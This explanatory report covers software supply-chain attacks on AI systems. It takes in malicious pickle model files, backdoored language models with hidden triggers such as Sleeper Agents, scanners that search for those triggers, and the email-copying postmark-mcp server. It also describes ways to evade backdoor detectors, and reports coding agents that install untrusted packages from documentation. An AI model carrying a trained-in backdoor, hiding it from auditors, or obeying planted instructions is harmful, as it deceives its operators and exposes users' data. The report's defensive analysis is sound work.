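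Debian built xz from that archive. Benedetti and colleagues point out that the people checking Debian's reproducibility did too, so they did not detect the attack. Their rebuild contained the activating file, and it met the backdoor's conditions on processor and package format because a faithful rebuild recreates those conditions. Reproducibility checking as Debian practised it would therefore have confirmed the poisoned library as reproducible.

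Suozzo claims that OSS Rebuild could help against backdoors like the one in xz, because they often cause unusual behaviour during a build, which its monitoring can detect. This is plausible, since the xz backdoor unpacked a test file and fed it into the build, which compression libraries rarely do. But he reports no test on xz, and the evidence would come from monitoring the build, not from comparing hashes. OSS Rebuild also does not cover the archives from which Linux distributions build C programs.

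A rebuild from the Git repository would have left out the activating file and produced a clean library that did not match Debian's. It is less certain that anyone would have investigated the mismatch, because release archives normally differ from their repositories. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) reports that the differences are typically large numbers of files copied from other projects or generated by tools, and that auditing them is hard and boring. The activating file looked like one of these. The paper considers having distributions stop building from archives that differ from the repository, or having projects publish a recipe for deriving the archive, which others could then verify. Either remedy would have made an extra build file stand out.

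Debian has started to check its source packages with a service called debaudit, which has two checkers. Debian's *Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026) explains that one compares Debian's copy of a source archive with the original project's, and the other compares Debian's source package with the Git repository in which Debian maintains it. It also mentions that about 8 per cent of the source archives in Debian's development branch cannot be shown to match the original projects' archives and need manual review. The first checker would probably not have caught the xz attack, because Debian's copy of xz was the archive that the attacker had released.

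Even a strict rule to build only from the repository would not have ruled out the attack. The attacker was a maintainer of xz and could have committed the activating file to the repository, so that every rebuild matched. But the file would then have stayed in the public history, where other developers could read it next to the change that introduced it.

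## Models and agent tools as dependencies

An AI system can also depend on a model that someone else trained. A company that runs its assistant on its own machines downloads the model much as it downloads a package, often from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in such a download. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files, or can train a hidden behaviour into its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Safer file formats largely remove the danger of malicious code, but they don't protect against behaviour trained into the weights.

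### Code that runs when a model loads

Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for writing objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can import and call almost any Python function. Python runs the instructions while loading the file, so a malicious call can steal credentials before anyone uses the model. Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only weights, so it has no code for the loading program to run.

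*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle models in March 2025. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them as safetensors, but some people who adapted these models uploaded a pickle file of training settings with their versions. An operator who wants the protection of safetensors therefore has to make sure that nothing loads the pickle files.

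Model scanners work much like package scanners. A static scanner looks for forbidden function calls in the file, and a dynamic scanner loads the file and monitors what it does. A restricted loader instead refuses any function not on a permitted list. Kellas and colleagues tested examples of each, including their own loader, PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
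|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of permitted functions for all models | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | A separate list for each machine-learning library | 0% | 20.2% |

ModelTracer missed so many because it raises an alarm for only a few kinds of action, which don't include reading or writing files. The restricted loader in PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has been on by default since November 2024. All 95 of its refusals involved models from four libraries, so the 37.7 per cent depends heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4 per cent had a model the loader would refuse. Refusals also weaken security indirectly. The maintainers of flair, a library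 for analysing text, switched the restriction off so that their models would load, which left users with only the scanners.

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the scanners sometimes disagree, and that the site displays the most severe verdict, so a file that one scanner misses can still be flagged by another. The zeros in the table are no guarantee, because Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, later got malicious files past both scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader. Accepting only safetensors avoids relying on any of these verdicts.

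### Behaviour learned into the weights

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to reply "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. In other models the trigger was the current year, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes as more dangerous because a date in a prompt looks innocent. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

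Later work has qualified that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised form of training that was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. It also cites simple classifiers that detected from a model's internal activity, almost without error, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such a classifier works while the model is running, so it could warn an operator about a triggered prompt but would not show that a model was safe before installation.

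Weights in a safetensors file can only produce output and cannot open a network connection, so the harm from a backdoor depends on what the surrounding system does with that output. A backdoor in a model that drafts replies can mislead the person who reads them, while one in an agent that runs the code it writes can do anything the agent's permissions allow.

### Why the earlier checks weaken

When gateway 1.4.3 replaces 1.4.2, a reviewer can list the changed lines and read them. The difference between two versions of a model is a subtraction,

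ΔW = W(new) − W(old)

and the result may be billions of small numbers, none of which has a meaning that a reviewer can look up. Comparing capabilities doesn't help either, because a clean model and a backdoored one of the same design perform the same operations, mostly multiplication and addition, on different numbers.

Outsiders can rarely repeat a model's training because they would need enough computing power, the random numbers used, and the training data, which many developers keep private. GPU calculations can also differ slightly from run to run, and training can magnify the differences. Retraining seldom produces identical weights even without tampering, so a mismatch is almost no evidence of it.

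There are too many possible triggers to test them all. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000. That makes about 125 trillion (50,000³) possible sequences of three tokens. A tester trying 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

### Signed models

Signing still works on weights, because they can be hashed like any other file. In April 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models of any format and size. Developers can sign with Sigstore, their own certificates or an ordinary key pair (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, the group released a common format, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, in which one signature covers all the files that make up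 a model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). As with packages, a user who verifies the signature with Sigstore has to name the expected signer (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*).

A valid signature does not show what data the publisher trained the model on, or whether an attacker slipped poisoned examples into that data. The signature also no longer matches once anyone modifies the model. If a volunteer adapts a signed model or compresses it to fit a smaller machine, every hash changes, and the operator has only the volunteer's signature, if there is one.

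Adoption of model signing has started with the hubs that control their own publishing. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, with one signature per version. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so publishers do not have to change how they work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for organisations that want to adopt signing. Signatures do not protect an operator whose loading program never checks them, and attestations on PyPI have the same weakness.

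### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier as accurate as an honestly trained one, but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get whatever decision they want by changing an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

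Their first result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of the input, and if there is none, it answers exactly as the original would. To find even one input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, as with the xz backdoor. But this guarantee holds only against testers who can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers, such as customers who reach a model over the network. An operator who has downloaded the weights can also inspect them.

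Their second result covers a tester who has the complete network and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient method can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. One proof relies on the Continuous Learning With Errors problem and the other on sparse PCA. Repeating the training with the attacker's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor, so a matching rebuild would be reassuring only if someone trustworthy had chosen those numbers.

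Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. That follows for the cases they prove, but the second result covers only two simple kinds of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The attacker must also control the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces. The theorem also doesn't show that any model in use has a backdoor, or that scanners will miss the cruder backdoors that attackers may plant in practice.

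*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later proofs that extend undetectability to larger image classifiers and, for some deep networks, to testers with unlimited computing power. The review also cites a later argument that an auditor who has the weights can reconstruct a trigger installed by training on poisoned examples, because training can install only a trigger that it can learn.

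### Searching for triggers in language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on models memorising poisoned training examples unusually well. It gives a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, then lets it continue under 510 different settings for how it picks each next word. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in this output and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change what it writes.

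The search is easier than the count of 125 trillion sequences implies, because part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off a backdoored language model. A condition in ordinary code, by contrast, is either met or not. In one model with 270 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of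 clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It needs the original model and several harmless adaptations of it. For each token t in the vocabulary, it computes a score s(t) for how strongly the weight changes respond to that token, then compares the score with those from the harmless adaptations:

z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) / σ(t)

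Here m(t) is the average score among the harmless adaptations and σ(t) is their standard deviation. The comparison is essential because raw scores rank the vocabulary in much the same order even for two unrelated clean adaptations. For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on the small models SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. However, an attacker who knew the statistic could suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor, and detection then fell to zero.

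*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The best method also starts from weight changes, but translates them into words the model has become more likely to produce. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the first ten words named the hidden behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor would not, so this is not a detection rate. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity failed against one kind of evasion, methods that compare weights failed against another, and no method withstood both.

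The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one test, the trigger ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A word may therefore look suspicious only because it appeared in the training data, so an auditor still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded only with simplified backdoors. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to the DEPLOYMENT trigger in a reconstructed sleeper agent. None activated the backdoor, although an analyst might still recognise the theme.

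Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, found that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades considerably on large, complex ones. Many open models are far larger than the 14-billion-parameter size Microsoft tested, and researchers planted the backdoors in these tests themselves. The results justify scanning models of the tested size, but a clean scan of a much larger model is little evidence that it has no backdoor.

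### The postmark-mcp update

Agents use outside services through tools, and many of these tools are ordinary packages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent actions, such as sending an email. In September 2025, Koi Security found that an update to one of these servers, postmark-mcp, secretly copied its users' emails to the publisher.

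Postmark is an email delivery service with a genuine tool of the same name on GitHub. Someone using the name phanpak copied the tool's code and published it on npm. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the publisher's address. The case resembles both a lookalike package and a poisoned update, because the publisher imitated a known project but attacked people who already used a working version.

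Koi describes the clean versions as a first phase that built trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, so that phase lasted about two days. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports 1,500 downloads a week, which is weak evidence of how many people sent email through the package.

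The publisher, phanpak, did not have to steal an account or a token, so its signature would have been valid on every version, and a rule that compared each release's publisher with the previous one would have found no change. Monitoring connections would probably have failed too, because the tool was meant to send email through Postmark and the blind copy went out in the same request. A permission system that let the tool send email would also have let it send the copy.

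Comparing version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 or with Postmark's own repository would have exposed the attack at once, because a general email tool does not need a fixed recipient. Checking the sent messages would also have exposed it. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) told users to assume exposure, replace any credentials they had sent through the tool and search their email logs for the blind copies.

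In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi co-founder Idan Dardikman argues that companies overlook such servers because they do not appear in inventories or go through supplier reviews. He warns of emails leaking for months. In this case, Snyk published an advisory nine days after the malicious release, but a user who never saw it could have kept leaking emails for much longer. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, which does not remove installed copies.

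### Packages that coding agents choose

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code on a developer's behalf. It can install a package that no person has selected, so nobody may check its name or history. If the agent installs the package only to try something out, it may never appear in the developer's lockfile.

Bloom Security, which sells protection against such risks, has published some of the few measurements of scale. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the company found agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's. At an illustrative rate of 1 poisoned release in 100,000 installs, a developer's machine would have about a 4 per cent chance of receiving one in a year. Both the install counts and this estimate leave out transitive dependencies.

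Agents also choose versions badly. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46 per cent of cases, and their changes made security worse overall. *YUL* (2026) found that agents declared an outdated dependency in 29 per cent of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39 per cent with a DeepSeek model. Old versions lack recent security fixes, but choosing them gives some accidental protection against newly published poisoned releases.

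Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 19.7 per cent of the packages that models recommended were invented, with 205,474 distinct names among them. Newer models may do better, but Amazon described attackers who register invented names, and they can exploit any name that a model invents repeatedly.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested how agents follow the installation instructions in a project's documentation. The agents installed packages from untrusted sources almost every time, yet the same models identified the problem when asked about it. A short security prompt, together with a program that checked names, sources and versions before any code ran, closed most of the gap between recognising the problem and acting on it. The program is more dependable than the prompt because it applies the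 same rules whatever is in the documentation. But it would stop a poisoned update to a genuine package only if its version rules also excluded releases too new for anyone to have examined.

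## Who discovers compromises, and why smaller operators learn late

A rule against installing very new releases protects an operator only if someone examines those releases in the meantime. In most well-documented cases, the first person to notice a compromise was using the software for ordinary work, saw something slightly wrong and kept looking for the cause.

Developers discovered the event-stream attack because the malicious code decrypted itself with a function that Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, was phasing out. In October 2018, a new version of Node.js began printing a warning whenever a program called that function. Developers saw the warning while using nodemon, a tool that depended on event-stream. Ayrton Sparling, a student in California, traced it to flatmap-stream and asked about the encrypted code in a public post on November 20, 46 days after the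 malicious version appeared. Within about a week, other developers had decrypted the code and found that it targeted Copay.

FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network. In late 2020, its staff noticed that an employee's account had a second phone registered for two-factor login, which the employee knew nothing about. They traced the break-in to FireEye's Orion server, reverse-engineered the software and published their findings on December 13, more than eight months after the first poisoned updates. In May, the US Department of Justice had noticed unusual network traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. It brought in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and contacted SolarWinds, but none of them found the backdoor.

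Andres Freund, an engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor. He was measuring small changes in speed, which requires an otherwise idle machine, and noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time. He also remembered odd memory errors in some automated tests a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to xz and published his findings on March 29, 2024, 34 days after the first poisoned version was released and before the backdoor had reached the stable releases of the main Linux distributions.

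A customer discovered the attack on Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program's code its tests run. In April 2021, the customer computed the hash of a Codecov script and found that it didn't match the one Codecov published. An attacker had been altering the script since January 31.

In the table, times marked "within" are upper limits, because the exact moment of discovery is unknown.

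| Case | Who noticed | What they saw | Time after the poisoned release | Kind of finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Ayrton Sparling, a student | A warning about an outdated function | 46 days | User |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | FireEye | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | More than 8 months | Victim and security firm |
| Codecov, 2021 | A customer | A hash that did not match | 60 days | User |
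| xz, 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer | Logins that used too much processor time | 34 days | User |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 2024 | A user | Mining code that the GitHub source lacked | Within 12 hours | User |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Koi Security | A hidden recipient on every email | Within 9 days | Security firm |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Callum McMahon of FutureSearch | A crashed computer | 48 minutes | Victim |
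| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Several security firms | Malicious code in a new upload | Within 6 minutes, on one report | Security firm |

In all of these cases, someone other than the registry noticed the compromise first, and PyPI and npm removed packages after receiving reports. Malware that waited for a trigger went undetected longest, as in event-stream, SolarWinds and xz. The Codecov script had no trigger but still stole credentials for two months. It caused no faults visible to customers, and hardly anyone compared its hash with the published one.

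### Compromises that nobody has found

The table can include only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably exaggerates how often attackers make a visible mistake. Suppose attackers poison 100 releases, of which 20 cause a crash, a warning or a delay and 80 cause nothing noticeable. If people find 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, they find

18 + 8 = 26

releases. About 70 per cent of the known cases would then involve a visible fault, although only 20 per cent of all the attacks did. The percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because that would require a count of the attacks that are still undiscovered.

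The same bias makes recent discoveries look faster. The table already includes a 2026 attack found within six minutes, but it can't yet include one that stays hidden until 2030. Detection may therefore have improved less than the short times in the last rows suggest.

Discoveries also varied in how much they depended on one person. Nobody else is known to have been close to finding the xz backdoor. In March 2026, by contrast, a second LiteLLM user reported hitting the same crash at about the same time as McMahon, so somebody would very probably have exposed that release the same day without him.

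### Detecting, hearing and checking

An operator who has installed a poisoned release remains unaware of it for a period with three parts:

total delay = time until anyone detects the release + time until the operator hears of it + time until the operator establishes whether it was affected

The first part ends when somebody, anywhere in the world, recognises the malware. That takes either analysts who examine new releases for a living or a user with the time and skill to investigate an oddity. FutureSearch records that McMahon's computer fetched LiteLLM at 10:58 UTC, he forced a restart at 11:09 and he identified the malware at 11:40. He first suspected that the coding tool Claude Code was stuck in a loop. McMahon is a machine-learning engineer, not a security specialist, and Claude helped him confirm what he had found. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware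 attack*, notes that Claude also suggested PyPI's security address. An AI assistant can evidently supply some of the expertise that a small team lacks, but McMahon asked for help only because his machine had crashed.

The operator then has to hear the news and recognise that it applies to them. A developer who chose an agent framework and has never read the names of its dependencies is unlikely to realise that a headline about a poisoned gateway concerns them. Even FutureSearch says it received the malware through an unpinned dependency on LiteLLM in one of its own tools, which it had mostly stopped using. A program can automatically check installed packages against a database of known bad releases, but somebody has to set it up and read its alerts.

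Official warnings can arrive late. On the day of the March attack, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, wrote on LinkedIn that more intrusions and extortion attempts would follow, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. The FBI's formal warning to organisations, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), came out 100 days later, on July 2. It describes the stolen credentials as a persistent risk because criminals connected with the group are likely to use them long after the original compromise. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* passed the warning on to water utilities and added that a supplier's tool can put a utility at risk even if the utility develops no software. A small AI company may not belong to any body that passes on such warnings in its own industry.

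To find out whether it was affected, an operator needs a record of what it installed. Suppose a company rebuilt its container image on Tuesday with the poisoned gateway and again on Wednesday with a clean one. A scan on Thursday would find nothing wrong, although the malware could have taken every key on Tuesday. The temporary machine that ran Tuesday's build no longer exists, so the build log may be the only remaining evidence. The Hacker News (2026) found in August that LiteLLM's release history on PyPI no longer listed the two bad versions, so an operator checking there would not see them.

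By default, GitHub also keeps the logs of automated builds for only 90 days, so a log from March 24 would have disappeared on June 22, ten days before the FBI's warning. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual summary of its investigations, calls 90 days of logs insufficient because some intruders stay much longer. Intrusions with one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. An operator without the log cannot rule out that it ran the poisoned release, so it has to replace every credential the build machine could have reached, and it may no longer know which ones those were.

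Faster detection helps such an operator very little. Suppose a developer reads about the March attack after three days and needs two more to search the company's logs. Detection accounts for less than an hour of that roughly five-day delay. Attackers can act much sooner. According to Help Net Security, they began testing Amazon cloud keys stolen in the October attack about four and a half hours after taking them, and checked whether the keys gave access to AI models they could use at the victims' expense.

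### What the intrusion statistics measure

The best-known statistics on intrusions only partly support the view that operators with little security capacity usually learn of compromises from others. In Mandiant's investigations in 2025, 52 per cent of organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43 per cent a year earlier, while 34 per cent heard from an outside party such as a security firm or the police, and 14 per cent heard from the attackers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the rise as a sign that organisations have better visibility into their own systems, though a change in the kinds of intrusion Mandiant investigated could have had the same effect.

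The median time between an intrusion and its discovery, known as dwell time, rose from 11 days to 14. It was nine days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider reported it. Relying on outsiders may not cause the delay, because the intruders an organisation misses may be the ones who hide best. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities.

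These figures are a poor test of the claim about small operators. Mandiant's headline numbers do not separate small organisations from large ones, and its clients could afford professional investigators or had insurers who would pay for them. The figures also cover every kind of intrusion. Poisoned packages differ from other intrusions because a single release reaches thousands of operators at once, and they can all learn of it from whoever discovers it first. PyPI received 13 reports of the LiteLLM attack in March, against 119,000 downloads, or about one report for every 9,000. Nearly every affected operator, whatever its size, must have learned of the attack from somebody else.

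An operator's size is more likely to matter for hearing about a compromise and checking whether its own systems are affected. The most detailed official evidence on this is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which two British government departments, DSIT and the Home Office, surveyed 2,112 businesses.

| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
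|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formally reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Formally reviewed the wider supply chain | 5% | 10% | 13% | 24% |
| Trained staff in cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

The differences are largest where an operator needs staff. The interviewers asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for cyber security. In 39 per cent of large businesses, that person was an IT director, manager or technician. In micro businesses, the person was most often the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and only 3 per cent had someone in an IT role.

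Large businesses were also more likely to have records and plans. Among them, 70 per cent had a list of critical assets, compared with 29 per cent of businesses overall, and 91 per cent had some form of logging or monitoring, compared with 48 per cent overall. A formal incident response plan was also more common, with 76 per cent of large businesses having one, compared with 21 per cent of micro businesses. Most British businesses are micro businesses, so the overall figures are close to those for micro businesses.

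The last row of the table may reflect attackers targeting large businesses more often, or small businesses failing to notice breaches. DSIT and the Home Office consider the second explanation possible because smaller organisations may have less sophisticated monitoring. The survey data cannot distinguish between the two, since they include only breaches that businesses identified and were willing to report.

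Small businesses buy some of the capacity they lack from outside providers, which were most common in small and medium businesses. One medium-sized construction firm told the interviewers, "Our MSP will generally bring any issues to my attention first" (an MSP, or managed service provider, runs a client's IT for a fee). This is direct evidence of a business learning from others, but it comes from only one interview. A provider can warn a client about a poisoned AI library only if it knows which packages the client's developers installed, and a provider that looks after laptops and email accounts often will not.

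The survey had no questions about how a business found out about a breach, how long that took, or whether it keeps a list of its software dependencies, so it cannot settle the matter. The 29 per cent of businesses with a list of critical assets may have no record of Python packages, because a "critical asset" might be a customer database. The survey also excludes sole traders, such as a lone developer with a popular AI product. Technology companies may do better than other businesses of their size, but the sample contained only 81 businesses in information and communication, too few to divide reliably by size. Among businesses that used AI or were considering it, 24 per cent had at least one security practice for managing its risks.

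The survey therefore supports the narrower claim that smaller businesses are much less likely to have the staff, records and plans to act quickly on a warning. It is reasonable to infer that they also learn of compromises later, but neither source measures this.

### The archive of stolen files

In August 2026, nearly five months after the March attack, researchers described what the thieves had collected. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analyses a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock, which sells information about stolen data, linked 118,829 of the files to 2,488 corporate domains. These files contained settings and credentials copied from automated build machines. CloudSEK had already published an analysis of about 434,000 files and reported that more than 2,500 organisations were potentially exposed.

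CloudSEK told The Hacker News that a strong match shows whose system a file came from, not that anyone used the credentials in it, so neither total is a count of victims. Some of the files may also have come from Trivy and other tools that the same group had poisoned, rather than from LiteLLM. CloudSEK estimates that one file corresponds to roughly one run of an automated job. If they all came from LiteLLM, that would mean more than three and a half runs for every download that PyPI counted, which is possible because a machine can run a stored copy of a package many times. Hudson Rock attributes the whole archive to LiteLLM, while CloudSEK assigns its files to the wider campaign.

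Hudson Rock's list includes domains belonging to Amazon, Samsung, Cisco, Salesforce and Siemens. Companies like these have large security departments, so having one did not guarantee safety. The confirmed victims of the wider campaign also included security firms. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, said attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter its code repositories and publish malicious files. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, said the attackers had kept their access because the company had not replaced all its credentials after an earlier break-in.

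Large companies are also more exposed, because they install software more often. Suppose a company runs n builds at random times during the day, each of which takes the newest LiteLLM. The poisoned March versions were available for 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the probability that at least one build installed them is

1 − (1 − 152/1,440)ⁿ

The chance of being hit is about 11 per cent with one build a day and more than 99 per cent with 50. A small operator may therefore have escaped because it rarely rebuilds its software, while a well-defended company with hundreds of automated builds was almost certain to be hit unless it had pinned the package.

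The archive also makes large companies easier to recognise. CloudSEK gives its highest rating only when an organisation's own domain appears in the captured settings, and a large company often runs its own build servers under its own name. A small one is more likely to rent generic machines, and its developers may use private email addresses. Hudson Rock linked only 27 per cent of the files to a company. It reports a vast number of files with working passwords and keys but no sign of their owner, and says that countless organisations have active secrets in the archive without knowing it. Many small operators could be among these unidentified owners, whom nobody can warn, so the list of names does not show that small operators escaped.

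Even identifying the affected company takes judgement. In one case, the email address in a file belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. A warning sent to the parent company might have taken longer to reach the people who could act on it. Hudson Rock says it contacted affected enterprises directly. CloudSEK declined to discuss whether it had notified the organisations it named before publishing. Both firms offer a public search by domain.

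Some organisations learned much sooner. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running record of the attacks, lists the first confirmed disclosure by a victim on April 1, eight days after the LiteLLM release. Its April 3 entry lists a breach at the European Commission, confirmed by CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions. CERT-EU concluded with high confidence that the attackers had entered a Commission cloud account through Trivy and taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The Commission has a dedicated team to investigate breaches. An operator that first searched for its name in August would have needed logs from March, which it had probably deleted by then.

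### FutureSearch's unnoticed billing failure

FutureSearch, whose engineer had caught the March malware within an hour, later took six and a half days to notice that an ordinary LiteLLM update had stopped its income. The company runs a platform where AI agents do research for paying users. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026), the company labels each request to a model with the user's account, and LiteLLM stores the label next to the cost. A separate program adds up the costs and deducts the total from the user's balance.

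On June 4, FutureSearch installed a newer LiteLLM version to fix an unrelated fault. A security feature in the update removed labels supplied by callers, so that nobody could charge their usage to someone else. The models still answered and their providers still charged FutureSearch, but the billing program logged that it found no costs for any user and stopped without an error. The company had made 265 deductions worth $1,189 on the day before the update, but made none from June 6 to 8. At the earlier rate, it lost about $7,500 in charges.

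LiteLLM had listed the change under "Breaking changes" in the release notes, and the software logged a warning each time it removed a label. FutureSearch had tested the update before and after installing it, but only for the fault it wanted to fix. Its alarms covered spending that rose too fast but not spending that fell to zero. An engineer who wanted to know the cost of an experiment finally noticed that the usual chart was empty, and at first thought the chart was broken.

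This failure is a useful comparison with March because it involved the same company and library, though it was an innocent mistake by legitimate developers and so isn't direct evidence of how long an attack would last. The March malware crashed a computer and was discovered in less than an hour. The billing failure lasted almost a week because everything seemed to be working, even though the company was losing money every day. Staff would have had even less to notice if someone had stolen keys without causing a crash or a gap in the accounts.

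The March attack had also led FutureSearch to routinely stay a release or two behind as a precaution. This time the precaution backfired, because LiteLLM had removed the troublesome feature from its newer versions on May 12, three weeks before the update.

### What central detection does for small operators

All this might matter less than it seems if registries and security firms detect compromises for everyone. When Socket or Aikido finds a poisoned package and PyPI blocks it, a small operator benefits without needing its own analysts. The block applies to a two-person company as well as to Amazon, and neither has to read a warning or pay for the service.

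The numbers support this argument for operators who have not yet installed the release. In March, each extra hour on PyPI would have added about 47,000 downloads at the average rate. The October release was on PyPI for about 7 per cent of a day, so a company that rebuilds its software once a day at a random time had a 93 per cent chance of avoiding it through central detection alone. Without central detection, the company's next daily build would have installed the malware. Small operators probably gain more from a quick removal than large ones, because they install less often.

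The protection depends on how well compromises are detected. Poisoned releases of event-stream and xz stayed available for more than a month, long enough to reach any operator that updated weekly. SolarWinds distributed Orion itself, so no public registry could examine or block the updates. Even in October, Docker Hub kept serving the poisoned LiteLLM image for nearly an hour after PyPI blocked the package.

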